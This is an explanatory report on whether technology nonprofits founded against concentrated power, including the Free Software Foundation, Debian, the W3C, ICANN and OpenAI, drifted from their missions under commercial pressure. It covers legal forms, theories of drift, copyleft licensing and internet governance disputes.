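# How technology nonprofits founded to prevent concentrated power fared under commercial pressure

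## What an anti-concentration mission is and how to tell whether it drifted

Since the 1980s, programmers, engineers and investors have founded nonprofits to stop a technology from falling under one owner's control. The Free Software Foundation promotes software that users may copy and change. The Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox web browser. The Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research group. Some of these organizations came to depend on money from companies with interests of their own. Critics accuse some of abandoning their purpose, while others have kept it for decades.

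An anti-concentration mission is a stated purpose of preventing any one company, state or person from controlling a technology. Mission drift is a lasting move away from the founding purpose, in the charter's text or in the organization's conduct.

### What the founders promised

In *The GNU Manifesto*, the programmer Richard Stallman (1985) asked for help writing a free operating system called GNU. He objected to the hold that sellers had over users, because only the owner of a program's source code, the text that programmers write and edit, could fix or change the program. He wrote that with GNU, users would no longer be "at the mercy of one programmer or company", and he later backed this promise with a license.

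In 1998, the US government wanted to give up its role in the domain name system, which translates internet names into numeric addresses. The system needs a single authoritative list at its root, because with competing lists the same name could lead to two different places. In a policy statement in the Federal Register (1998), the Department of Commerce invited engineers, businesses and users to form a private nonprofit to take over the government's role, with rules to prevent "capture by a self-interested faction". The department also wanted governments, acting as sovereigns, to stay out of managing names and addresses.

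In its manifesto, Mozilla (2007) described the internet as "a global public resource" that depends on "decentralized participation worldwide". It welcomed commercial involvement, asked for a balance between profit and public benefit, and named no adversary. A promise of balance is hard to break, because a board can defend almost any revenue decision as balanced.

OpenAI's founders worried about one person gaining too much power. In September 2017 two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to their co-founder Elon Musk that the goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that the terms he wanted could make him the dictator. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.) OpenAI (2024) published the email during a legal dispute with Musk and chose which correspondence to include. The OpenAI Charter, a public statement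 of principles from 2018, uses milder wording, committing OpenAI to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

Stallman and Mozilla wanted to spread control out so that nobody would hold it. The domain name policy and OpenAI's plan left a point of control in place and were meant to make its holder trustworthy. If a free software group drifts from its mission, users still have the code, but an organization that keeps the internet's root list or owns the most capable AI system becomes the concentrated power its founders feared.

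### Five legal forms

The main cases are American, and they use five legal forms, sometimes in combination. An organization's legal form determines who may take money out, who may change its purpose and who may go to court.

A 501(c)(3) charity, named for a section of the US tax code, may run a surplus and pay reasonable salaries, but it may not pay the surplus to owners or insiders. Lawyers call this rule the nondistribution constraint. Under the US Internal Revenue Service's *Organizational test*, a charity's founding documents must limit it to exempt purposes, and its assets must permanently serve such purposes. If the charity closes, its assets go to another exempt purpose or to a government for public use. A charter that would give them to the charity's members fails the test, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2019).

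The board of a charity can usually amend its purpose, in some organizations only with a vote of the members, as long as the new purpose is also exempt. The tax rules keep a charity from becoming its directors' property, but they allow it to replace an anti-concentration mission with, say, general computer education. State law adds a check by treating assets legally bound to a particular charitable purpose as a charitable trust, which a state attorney general can enforce. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that typically only directors and the attorney general have standing, the legal right to bring a case. A user who feels betrayed can complain to the attorney general but usually cannot sue.

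Several foundations that manage open-source software are 501(c)(6) organizations, or trade associations. Under the IRS's *Audit Technique Guide*, the purpose of such an organization is to promote its members' common business interest. Members may not take its earnings, although it may refund dues in proportion to what each member paid. It may devote itself entirely to lobbying for the shared interest. Auditors check that it does not serve only a segment of a line of business, which offers some protection against a small clique of firms. Companies that steer it toward the needs of their industry are using it as Congress intended. The guide lists no condition like the permanent dedication of assets required of a charity. The members, or the board they elect, can normally change the organization's purpose, so an anti-concentration mission lasts only as long as the members want it. A lawsuit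 over such a change would normally have to come from them too.

A nonprofit can also own or control a company. The company may sell shares and pay dividends to outside investors, while the nonprofit's share of the profit stays under the nondistribution constraint. The nonprofit's board can amend the nonprofit's purpose, but the company's purpose depends on the votes attached to each class of stock. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General, for example, the nonprofit holds special stock that gives its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and only that board can decide to give up the stock. An attorney general can sue the nonprofit over how it uses such powers. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, an opinion article published before the agreement, warned that if the nonprofit lost direct control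 of the company, the attorney general would still supervise the nonprofit, but the nonprofit might be unable to carry out a court's orders. US law also taxes private foundations on large business holdings, though the IRS allows an exception for certain independently run companies whose voting stock a foundation wholly owns.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with an added duty. Investors own it and may receive dividends. In Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The directors and stockholders can amend that certificate by vote. Stockholders may sue over the balance, but courts defer to directors who acted with care and without a conflict of interest. The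 people the mission is supposed to protect cannot sue. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that scholars therefore doubt the form can constrain directors. It allows them to favor the mission, which directors of ordinary companies are already largely free to do.

A purpose trust holds property, such as voting shares, for a declared purpose instead of for named people. The settlor, who sets up the trust, appoints trustees, who may use the property only for that purpose. The trust agreement normally specifies who can change its terms. In an ordinary trust, beneficiaries can take a careless trustee to court. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so the settlor or a court must name an enforcer, and a bad choice makes the trust close to worthless. The AI company Anthropic uses a purpose trust. Its legal advisers say the enforcers are the company itself and groups of stockholders who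 have held large enough stakes for long enough. The chapter points out that these stockholders might well sue trustees who harmed the company, but presumably not trustees who let it do something unsafe and profitable.

### Why organizations drift

The oldest of the main explanations for mission drift does not depend on outside money. Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, published *Political Parties* in 1911 after years among European socialists. He reasoned that a large organization has to delegate work to full-time officials, who learn the business, control the newspaper and the funds, and come to depend on their posts for a living. Ordinary members lack the time and knowledge to replace them. The officials then start to protect the organization for its own sake and avoid any action that might endanger it, even if the founding purpose calls for that action. Michels chose socialist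 parties because they had organized against rule by a few, so if it appeared there, it would appear anywhere. He called this tendency an iron law, which is too strong. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, described an American printers' union with lasting two-party competition.

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity in the American South. The agency needed local allies, so it handed much of its farm program to the region's agricultural colleges and their extension services, which had close ties to the better-off farmers. This won protection for the agency's power program, but the agency also took on its allies' views, to the point of opposing other federal farm programs and retreating from public ownership of land around its reservoirs.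 Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organization's leadership or policymaking to ward off a threat. Sometimes the outsiders get only a title, but in this case they got real power without any amendment to the agency's founding law. A nonprofit that gives a large company a board seat to avoid a conflict with it risks taking on the company's views in the same way.

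*The External Control of Organizations* (1978), by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, explains outside influence through resource dependence. An outsider gains influence over an organization when it provides something important, it can freely decide whether to keep providing it, and the organization has few alternatives. A funder that provides 60 percent of a budget may have little influence if three others are ready to replace it, while the only possible supplier of a cheap but essential part may have a great deal. Organizations can protect themselves by finding more sources or building reserves. They can also invite the supplier onto the board, but this can give the supplier influence over the organization's goals, which is the problem Selznick described.

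In "The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise" (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained why people would trust a nonprofit. A donor who pays for famine relief abroad cannot see whether the food arrives, so an owner could deliver less and keep the difference. The nondistribution constraint removes most of the reason to cheat by barring a nonprofit from paying its profits to the people who control it. The constraint does not govern the organization's purpose, so a nonprofit can obey it fully and still drift far from its mission. It also prevents a nonprofit from selling shares in its profits, so the organization has to live on gifts, fees and loans. This hardly matters for a mission that needs little equipment, but a mission that needs billions of dollars puts the board under pressure to find a way around the rule.

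More recent work on companies combines these ideas. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company and plans to raise profits by making it dirty. A small shareholder who would prefer the clean company sells anyway, because one vote among millions seems to change nothing. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and make the company dirty themselves. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the threat in an AI startup comes instead from engineers and cloud-computing suppliers who hold a stake in future profits and could cripple the company by leaving. Limits on shareholders' votes do not constrain them. The argument fits resource dependence well, but it relies heavily on one episode at OpenAI in 2023, and the chapter presents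 its account of that board's thinking as speculation.

### Text, conduct and outcome

An invented example shows the difference between three things that people often confuse. Suppose volunteers started a charity in 2005 to prevent any single company from controlling digital street maps, and its charter commits it to publishing every map for anyone to copy.

In one version of the charity's history, the board shortens the charter in 2015 to "promote useful mapping" but goes on publishing everything. Only the text has drifted. Nobody is worse off yet, though the next board would be free to publish less. In another version, the charter stays the same, but a carmaker that pays most of the budget receives corrections six months before the public does. That is drift in conduct, and anyone who reads only the charter will miss it. In a third version, the charity changes neither its charter nor its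 conduct, but a phone maker installs its own map on every handset, and soon nearly all drivers use that one. This is a failure of outcome rather than drift, because the charity keeps its purpose while power in its field concentrates anyway.

Drift in the text is the easiest to establish, since anyone can compare two versions of a document. Drift in conduct is harder to establish because it requires judging whether a change is lasting. A board that breaks a promise and then restores it has made a mistake but hasn't drifted. The judgment also depends on the baseline. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, so a later fall in publishing looks much less like drift when compared with the Charter than with the hopes of 2015. Drift is hardest to judge from outcomes, because a field may concentrate despite a nonprofit's best work, and might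 have concentrated sooner without it.

### Six questions for every case

The theories and the legal forms suggest six questions to ask about each organization.

1. Who can amend the charter? A board that can do it alone can do it in one meeting, under pressure.
2. Who pays? The payer's share of the budget matters, and so does the time it would take to replace the payer.
3. Who picks the board? Directors may choose their own successors, members may vote, or funders may hold reserved seats.
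4. Who outside can block it? This may be an attorney general, a court or a mission guardian, meaning a person or body that can overrule investors to protect a company's mission and that investors did not choose.
5. Can users leave with the product? With published code they can start a fork, an independent continuation of the project. They cannot fork a data center.
6. How much capital does the mission need? The more it needs, the harder it is to live on gifts and fees.

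The answers come from a few well-known organizations, which became known by succeeding on a large scale or quarreling in public. A small foundation that kept its word for twenty years leaves little record, as does one that ran out of money in its third year, so nobody can say what share of such organizations drift. The features that might cause drift also tend to occur together. An organization that needs a great deal of capital is likely to have investors, a supplier it cannot replace and a product that users cannot take away. If it drifts, a handful of cases is too few to tell which of these caused it.

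## Free software from 1983: a mission written into the license

Richard Stallman joined the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1971. Its programmers had long shared their software, Stallman recalled in *The GNU Project*. By the early 1980s that practice was fading, and more programs came without source code and under nondisclosure agreements. In 1983 he announced GNU, a free replacement for Unix, the operating system that AT&T owned and many universities used. He then resigned from the laboratory so that MIT would have no legal excuse to stop him from giving GNU away. In 1985 he founded the Free Software Foundation, a charity, to raise money for the work.

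In the GNU Manifesto, Stallman promised that everyone could change and redistribute GNU and that no distributor could restrict its further redistribution. Companies could still charge for copies, support and teaching. He admitted that programmers would probably earn less this way.

Stallman asked computer makers for machines and money, and individuals for code. The plan needed little capital. Unix consisted of hundreds of small programs with documented interfaces, so volunteers could each rewrite one in their spare time and expect the pieces to fit together. Only the kernel, the central program that manages the hardware, needed a small group working closely together. GNU's kernel was still unfinished when Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, released Linux in 1991. Torvalds soon adopted the foundation's license, and Linux combined with GNU programs made a complete free system.

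### How copyleft works

Stallman kept GNU under copyright rather than putting it in the public domain. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that a company could change a public-domain program and sell the result as a closed product, leaving its customers without the freedom the author intended. Copyleft is a license term requiring distributed modified versions to carry the same freedoms. The foundation put it into the GNU General Public License (GPL), first published in 1989 and revised in 1991 (GPLv2) and 2007 (GPLv3).

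Copyleft relies on ordinary copyright. Programmers own the copyright in their code as soon as they write it, and anyone else needs permission to copy, change or distribute it. The GPL gives everyone that permission in advance, without a fee or a signature. In return, anyone who distributes the program, changed or unchanged, must do so under the GPL, provide the source code and build scripts, and add no further restrictions. A company that ignores these conditions has no other permission to distribute the program, so the copyright holder can sue it for infringement.

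Under GPLv2, a violation ends the violator's rights automatically, and only the copyright holders can restore them. In *Software Freedom Law Center Guide to GPL Compliance*, Moglen and Choudhary (2014) describe a company that had to contact the copyright holders of more than 100 packages after it discovered old violations. Under GPLv3, by contrast, violators who stop get their rights back unless a copyright holder contacts them within 60 days, according to the GNU Project's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3*. First-time violators who receive a notice have 30 days to fix the problem.

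Each recipient's license comes directly from the program's authors, so customers keep their rights even if their supplier loses its own or is bought by another company. A board can amend a charter, but it cannot revoke permissions that others already hold, so the license binds later owners in a way that a charter does not.

A program's sole copyright holder is not bound by its license and can make the next version proprietary. In a GNU Project (2017) mailing list discussion, one participant warned developers that they might "go evil" in this way themselves, and that many users would stay with them. Users would still have the last free version and could fork it.

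The right to fork protects users even when nobody exercises it, because it limits how badly a maintainer can treat them. Programmers have also used it against the foundation. In 1997, some who were frustrated with the slow development of GCC, GNU's compiler, started a fork called EGCS. It attracted so many developers that in 1999 the foundation made it the official GCC. But a fork copies only the code. It still needs skilled maintainers, servers and a new name that users will trust, and these needs grow with the size of the program.

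### What assignment to the foundation adds and risks

For many GNU programs, the foundation asks contributors to transfer their copyrights to it. The legal reason, Moglen explains in *Why the FSF Gets Copyright Assignments from Contributors*, is that only a copyright holder can readily enforce the license, and enforcing it for a program with many authors may require all of them to cooperate. If the foundation owns all the copyrights, it can keep proper records and sue alone.

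Assignment also keeps copyrights away from employers. *It Matters Who Owns Your Copylefted Copyrights* (Kühn, 2021) points out that most contributors to large projects have signed employment contracts that give their copyrights to the company. Bradley Kühn works for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US charity that enforces the GPL, and formerly ran the foundation. He reports that executives of companies contributing to major projects have privately asked both organizations to reduce or end enforcement. He is on one side of that dispute, but the incentive is plausible, since a company that sells Linux products does not want its customers to worry about lawsuits.

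Because one foundation holds all the assigned copyrights, its capture or bankruptcy could lead it to neglect enforcement or try to release closed versions. The foundation reduces the second risk by promising, in its standard assignment contract, to distribute the code only on free terms. It also writes new versions of the GPL, and many programs allow use under GPLv2 "or any later version". According to the license, new versions will be similar in spirit, but a hostile board could try to interpret that phrase loosely. If a new version had weaker terms, existing users could keep following the old one, but a competitor could choose the new one.

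In 2021 the maintainers of GCC and of glibc, GNU's standard C library, stopped requiring contributors to assign their copyrights to the foundation. This made the projects less dependent on one charity, but if Kühn is right, it will gradually move the copyrights to employers.

### One modified program, three uses

Suppose a company takes a GPL program for managing video files and adds a faster search function.

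If the company ships the modified program to customers, it must give them the source code of the whole program, including the new function, or a written offer to supply it. The customers may change, copy and pass on the code. The company does not have to publish the source, and if it uses the program only internally, it does not have to release the source at all.

If the company runs the program on its own servers and lets customers search through a website, the ordinary GPL requires nothing, because no customer receives a copy. The foundation addresses this case with the Affero GPL (AGPL), whose current version dates from 2007. The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* describes its one added requirement: a company that modifies the program must let users of the server download the modified source. Other developers can then reuse the search function. The users still cannot control what the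 company's server does with their videos, and the source code does not show what other software is examining them. Google bans internal use of AGPL code, so the added requirement also limits adoption.

If a company puts a GPLv2 program into a video player that runs only software with the company's digital signature, the license entitles the buyer to the source code but probably not to run a changed version on that player. Stallman called this "tivoization" after TiVo, which used Linux this way in its television recorders. GPLv3 requires makers of consumer products to supply any keys or instructions needed to install modified software, unless nobody, including the maker, can install it. Moglen and Choudhary observed in 2014 that manufacturers who wanted to lock their products avoided GPLv3 programs.

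A California lawsuit has tested the older license, GPLv2. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the Software Freedom Conservancy bought a Vizio television in 2018, found GPLv2 software in it, and sued in 2021 for the source code. Today's General Counsel's *What the Vizio Ruling Means for Open Source and General Public License Compliance* reports that the court ruled in December 2025 that buyers must be able to modify the code and use it elsewhere, but Vizio need not ensure that it works on the same television. The Conservancy reads the decision more narrowly and says buyers are entitled to the scripts used to install the software.

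The Conservancy sued as a customer, although it did not write the software. If courts accept such claims, enforcement will no longer depend on copyright holders who may prefer to do nothing. Torque News reported that the case was scheduled for trial in August 2026.

### Debian and the Open Source Definition

Most people get Linux as part of a distribution, a collection of thousands of programs that somebody has chosen and tested together. Ian Murdock founded one of the largest, Debian, in 1993, and volunteers maintain it. In 1997 they adopted the Debian Social Contract, in which they promised to keep the system entirely free software, give their improvements back to the community, not hide problems, and put users and free software first. They also agreed to host some nonfree programs in a separate area for users who needed them.

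The contract came with guidelines for deciding whether a license is free. A license must allow people to redistribute the software, its source code and modified versions. It may not discriminate against people or fields of work, so a license that bans commercial use fails. The rights must also apply outside Debian, so that the project cannot negotiate a special deal for itself.

In 1998 Bruce Perens, who had led the drafting, removed the references to Debian and turned the guidelines into the Open Source Definition. He and Eric Raymond founded the Open Source Initiative to promote it and approve licenses. They wanted a term that would appeal to businesses more than "free software" did. Stallman objected that "open source" dropped the ethical argument. The definition accepts both copyleft licenses and permissive ones, which let anyone build a closed product as long as they credit the authors.

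Debian spreads power among its members, who elect a leader each year and need a three-to-one majority to amend the contract. A separate charity holds the project's money, so a donor cannot buy control by paying the organization that decides what goes into the system. In 2022 the members amended the contract to allow firmware, the closed software that runs inside components such as wireless cards, on the official installation media, because many computers could no longer install Debian without it. The amendment was a lasting retreat from the contract's earlier terms, but it was narrow and public, and it responded to hardware makers' practices rather than a funder's demand.

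### Linux, permissive licenses and Red Hat

Linux never moved to GPLv3. Torvalds wanted companies to return their improvements but did not think a software license should dictate how they designed hardware. He had also licensed the kernel without the "any later version" option. Gerwitz (2012), a free software programmer, notes that the kernel's contributors keep their copyrights, so changing the license would mean contacting each of them. This dispersed ownership prevents any company from buying Linux and closing it, but it also makes the license hard to strengthen.

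Many newer projects chose permissive licenses. Moglen and Choudhary called GPLv2 the most widely used free software license in 2014, but in 2015 the code-hosting site GitHub found the permissive MIT license on about 45 percent of its licensed projects, against about 22 percent for GPLv2 and GPLv3 together. WhiteSource, a company that scans software for license obligations, reported that copyleft licenses covered 59 percent of open-source components in 2012 and 33 percent in 2019. The samples differ, since GitHub's includes abandoned hobby projects and WhiteSource's covers what businesses use, but both suggest that copyleft lost its dominance. Companies could now get much of the free code they needed without accepting copyleft's conditions.

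Red Hat, which IBM bought in 2019, accepted the conditions and built a business around them. It sells subscriptions to Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), a distribution it supports for ten years or more. Volunteers used RHEL's published source to make a free copy called CentOS. Red Hat took over CentOS in 2014. In 2020 it announced that it would discontinue CentOS and keep the name for CentOS Stream, a preview of future RHEL releases. Two new projects, AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux, then began making free copies of RHEL.

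In June 2023 Mike McGrath, a Red Hat vice president, announced that CentOS Stream would be the only public source of RHEL-related code. Customers could still get the exact source through a private portal. In a second post, McGrath argued that Red Hat pays people to fix code that is five to ten years old and sends the fixes back to the original projects. He wrote that large organizations were using free copies to avoid paying for this work, and that companies that repackaged the code without adding anything threatened the business of open source.

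Kühn (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the GPL Issues*, agrees that the GPL never required Red Hat to publish its source to everyone. He objects to the subscription contract, which acknowledges customers' right to copy and share the software but lets Red Hat end their support and updates if they do. Red Hat argues that no license can force it to keep doing business with someone. Kühn concedes that the arrangement may well be legal but calls it contrary to the spirit of the GPL. That distinction seems right, because customers keep every right in the copy they have but may lose the next security update if they use those rights. No court has settled whether that threat is a "further restriction", which the GPL forbids.

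Red Hat made it harder for users to leave RHEL, but the copies survived, and competitors with enough engineers could still offer an alternative. AlmaLinux gave up exact copying and now promises only that software made for RHEL will run on it. Slashdot's *AlmaLinux Shows Advantages of ABI Compatibility After RHEL Restricted Source Code Access* (2026) reports that this let the project support older processors that RHEL had dropped. Rocky Linux, Oracle and SUSE work together to reproduce the RHEL source packages, according to OpenNET's *Выпуск Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.3 и 9.9* (2026), which also warns that the portal's terms create legal risks for anyone who redistributes the packages. *Triple Threat* (Hall, 2026) reports that AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux both matched RHEL 10.3 within five days of its release that November.

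### The foundation's purpose and the control of computing

The Free Software Foundation has kept its mission in the text of its license. When device makers found a way around the license, the foundation spent 18 months consulting the public on a stricter one, and it kept the stricter terms even though they drove some companies away. It helped that the foundation's money comes mainly from individuals' gifts and dues. Stallman resigned in 2019 after an outcry over his remarks about a sexual abuse case. Red Hat suspended its funding in 2021 because he had returned to the board, but the foundation kept him. That dispute concerned the foundation's leadership rather than its mission, but it suggests that a corporate donor had little power over the board. The same independence makes the board hard to correct, because the voting members who choose it are mostly the directors themselves.

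The foundation's conduct is harder to judge. In 2021 Kühn wrote that it lacked the capacity to pursue violations that the Conservancy had been reporting for years. A temporary staff shortage would not mean that the foundation had drifted from its mission, but if it never enforced its copyleft, the license would in practice resemble a permissive one. In a note added to Moglen's article in January 2025, the foundation said that it still collects copyrights to enforce the GPL.

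Control of computing dispersed only partly. Linux runs every one of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and most cloud servers, and no company can withdraw it from the others, a large change from the Unix of 1983. Ordinary users gained less. Android phones contain Linux, but many makers prevent owners from replacing it, and much of what people once did with their own programs now happens on companies' servers. The GNU Project admits that it sees no sensible license condition that would solve the server problem, and advises people to refuse such services. Free software failed to achieve the outcome it sought for these users, and may have contributed to that failure, since the largest cloud companies could build on Linux without paying for a license.

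## Internet standards and naming bodies, 1986 to 2016

The right to fork protects users less well on a network, because a computer is of little use unless it follows the same rules as the others. Four nonprofit bodies do most of the work of writing those rules for the internet and making sure that no two computers share an address.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which began in 1986, writes standards for moving data between computers, including those for email. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), founded in 1994 by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, writes standards for web pages and browsers. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private nonprofit formed in 1998 at the US government's request, decides which domain endings, such as .com, may exist and who runs each one. It also allocates blocks of numeric addresses to regional organizations. The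 Internet Society, a charity founded in 1992, gives the IETF a legal home and money. Companies that sponsor the IETF's work get no seat in return. Much of the society's income comes from the .org registry, which it tried to sell in 2019.

Of the four, only ICANN holds a point of control. The IETF says that its standards are voluntary and that it does not control or even patrol the internet. Anyone may read an IETF or W3C standard and build a product to it, and companies in W3C working groups must grant free licenses to the patents a standard requires. But a company that gets its preferred design into a standard gains an advantage, because its competitors must adopt that design to stay compatible. How much one company can gain depends on who takes part in setting the standard and how they decide.

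### Individuals at the IETF, organizations at the W3C

The IETF has very little that a company could buy. It is not a corporation and has no board of directors, members or dues, as ten Oever and Moriarty explain in a draft guide for newcomers. Alvestrand (2004) writes in *IETF Mission Statement* that individuals are the organization's fundamental unit because its process works best when it centers on people rather than companies or governments. A student formally has the same standing as an engineer from a large equipment maker.

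*HTTP Cookies* describes how a proposal becomes an IETF standard. Anyone may submit a draft. A working group discusses it, mostly by email, until its chair judges that there is rough consensus, meaning the group has dealt with the serious objections even if some people still disagree. A steering group then asks the whole IETF for final comments. If the steering group approves the draft, an editor publishes it as a numbered document that never changes, so any correction needs a new document. The IETF's motto, quoted in *IETF as model*, rejects "kings, presidents and voting" in favor of "rough consensus and running code".

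Because nobody counts votes, a company can't win by sending fifty employees. But engineers need salaries and travel money, so employers largely decide who can take part. The emphasis on running code also favors companies with many programmers and many users, since a standard that no major product supports has little effect.

The W3C's members are organizations, which pay dues based on their size and country and have one vote each. Working groups seek consensus. Until 2023 the Director, Berners-Lee, could overrule any remaining objections, but a council now decides them.

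Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025), in *Who shapes Web standards?*, used W3C records from July 2024 to count each organization's representatives in the W3C's working and discussion groups. In the chartered groups, which are open only to members, staff and invited experts, 20 of 397 organizations supplied half of the representatives. The Gini index, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 when one participant has everything, was 0.68 in these groups and 0.44 in the groups that anyone may join. Xavier and colleagues suspect that membership dues discourage smaller organizations. Google had 693 representatives across all groups, far more than Microsoft, which was second, and the four organizations with the most representatives were all major browser makers. US organizations supplied about 66 percent of members' representatives.

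A head count is a rough measure of influence, because a skilled editor can shape a standard more than ten silent attendees can, and Google's one vote counts the same as a university's. But a company with people in many groups can coordinate its positions and outlast its opponents in long discussions. *The WebStand Project* (2010) analyzed 20,697 emails that about 3,000 people sent to W3C lists between 2002 and 2006. The most active companies then were IBM, Microsoft and Oracle, so large companies have led for a long time, although not always the same ones.

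The largest companies can also leave and take a standard with them. Apple, Mozilla and the browser maker Opera started a separate group in 2004 because they disliked the W3C's plans for HTML, the language of web pages. In 2019 the W3C agreed to stop publishing a competing version and left HTML to that group, which Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla now steer. Ordinary members had no such option, because a standard has no practical effect if the main browsers ignore it.

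### The W3C's vote on copy protection

The browser makers' power mattered in the W3C's hardest dispute, which was over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME). Film studios wanted to prevent viewers from copying online video, and for years websites had relied on plugins, extra programs that users installed in their browsers. EME replaced the plugins with a standard interface. A web page uses it to pass an encrypted video and a key to a decryption module, which plays the video without letting the viewer save it. ETCentric's *W3C Officially Recommends EME Spec for DRM Protection* notes that the modules are proprietary and come from third parties.

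Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017), a hostile account, says the film industry's trade association joined the W3C and demanded copy protection, with strong support from Netflix. It says the W3C then allowed no real debate about whether to have it, so the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights charity and W3C member, proposed a compromise. US law can make it illegal to break copy protection even for a lawful purpose, such as finding a security flaw or adding captions for deaf viewers. Under the EFF's proposal, companies working on the standard would promise not to use such laws against people with lawful purposes.

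The W3C did not require that promise. Berners-Lee approved the standard in July 2017, arguing that it was better for users than the alternatives on security, privacy and accessibility (InfoQ, 2017). The EFF appealed, objecting in its letter to the W3C that members had never had a chance to decide on the promise, and that Berners-Lee, as Director, should not have overruled them without giving them that chance. *Statement Objecting To EME as a W3C Recommendation* (Pitts, 2017) is a formal objection from another member, the Ethereum Foundation, whose researchers study the security of web software.

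The members then voted, with 58.4 percent supporting the standard, 30.8 percent opposing it and 10.8 percent abstaining, according to ETCentric. That was a deep split for the W3C, which seeks consensus. Its chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, called the debate one of the most divisive in the organization's history, according to Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a "Recommendation or Web Standard"*. The W3C published the standard on September 18, 2017, and the EFF resigned.

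In its announcement, the W3C (2017) said that people could now watch protected video on all major platforms without plugins, and noted that the standard was already in wide use. Even Mozilla had added it to Firefox. This wide use is the W3C's best argument, since refusing approval would not have removed copy protection from browsers that already had it. It does not explain why the W3C approved the standard without the EFF's condition, when its approval was the only thing it had to bargain with.

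The decision also affected competition. Google, Microsoft and Apple own the main decryption modules, so a new browser needs permission from the maker of a rival browser to play films from the large streaming services. Earlier web standards had allowed anyone to build a complete browser without asking permission. The W3C followed its procedures and had a majority, but it permanently gave up that openness for this part of the web, which comes close to drift in conduct.

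### How the US government designed ICANN

Names and addresses raised a harder problem because only one organization can keep the official list. Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had managed the numeric addresses for decades under government contracts. In 1992 the company Network Solutions won a government agreement to register domain names. It became the only seller of names ending in .com, .net and .org, and it ran the main root server, from which the other root servers copied the list of endings. From 1995 it could charge $50 a year per name, of which 30 percent went into a fund for internet infrastructure.

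In 1998, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that handles internet policy, issued *Management of Internet Names and Addresses*, the policy statement that led to ICANN. The document, usually called the White Paper, reported widespread dissatisfaction with the lack of competition in domain name registration. Its four principles were stability, competition, private coordination and representation of users around the world.

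The government wanted to create competition by dividing the domain name business between registries and registrars. A registry keeps the master database for one ending, such as .com, and sells names wholesale. Registrars sell names from many registries to the public. Any number of registrars can compete to sell .com names, but only one company can keep the .com database, so some commenters warned that each registry would remain a monopoly. A business that has printed its .com address on everything it owns can't easily switch to another ending, so the .com registry could raise its price without losing many customers. These commenters wanted the registries to be run by nonprofits or publicly regulated. Supporters of the plan answered that new endings would put pressure on the old ones. NTIA found considerable merit on both sides and left the question to the new corporation, though it expected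 competition to be the best protection against monopoly behavior.

To prevent capture, the White Paper called for a board that balanced registries, registrars, engineers, internet providers and users, and for limits on government officials serving as directors. It suggested requiring large majorities for decisions. It also left the new corporation subject to antitrust law, so a company harmed by the corporation's abuse of power could sue.

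The White Paper suggested registry fees as a source of funding, and ICANN came to depend on registries and registrars for nearly all its income. This made it independent of governments without requiring donations. But the companies ICANN was supposed to oversee were also paying its staff, and its budget grew with their sales.

### The elections of 2000

In 2000 ICANN let ordinary users register online and elect five directors, one for each region of the world. About 34,000 people voted. North Americans chose Karl Auerbach, an engineer who had criticized ICANN for years, and Europeans chose Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association. Auerbach later had to sue ICANN to inspect its corporate records, and he won.

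ICANN did not repeat the elections. In 2002 its board let a Nominating Committee, whose members come mostly from ICANN's own constituent groups, choose half the directors. Defenders of the change argued that so few voters could not represent the world's internet users, and that a company or government could win a seat by registering its supporters. The second risk was real because nobody could reliably check who the voters were. But the elections had also brought in directors whom the industry and ICANN's staff would not have chosen. Today individual users have one of the board's 16 votes, through an advisory committee, which is much less representation than the White Paper described.

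### The end of US stewardship

The US government had planned to withdraw no later than September 30, 2000, but it stayed until 2016. ICANN managed the root under a contract with the Commerce Department, whose officials had to authorize every change to the root list. The department could also give the contract to someone else, so it was the only outsider that could take away ICANN's central function. Other governments objected to one state having this power over a global network.

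In 2014 the US Commerce Department announced that it would let its contract with ICANN end, provided that no government or intergovernmental organization took over the department's role. Four US states asked a federal court to stop the handover, but the judge refused, and the contract expired on October 1, 2016.

ICANN's new bylaws created the Empowered Community, a legal association of five groups, to replace the department as a check on the board. The groups represent the regional address organizations, the operators of national endings such as .de, the organizations concerned with general endings such as .com, individual users, and governments. The community can reject ICANN's budgets, strategic plans and ordinary changes to the bylaws. Changes to the fundamental bylaws, which contain ICANN's mission, need approval from the community and from three-quarters of the board.

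The community can also remove directors. Removing a director chosen by the Nominating Committee takes the support of three of the five groups, with no more than one objecting. A group that chose a director itself can remove that director by a three-quarters vote. Recalling the entire board takes the support of four groups. The community is a legal association, so it can enforce these powers in court, which ICANN's advisory groups could not do before.

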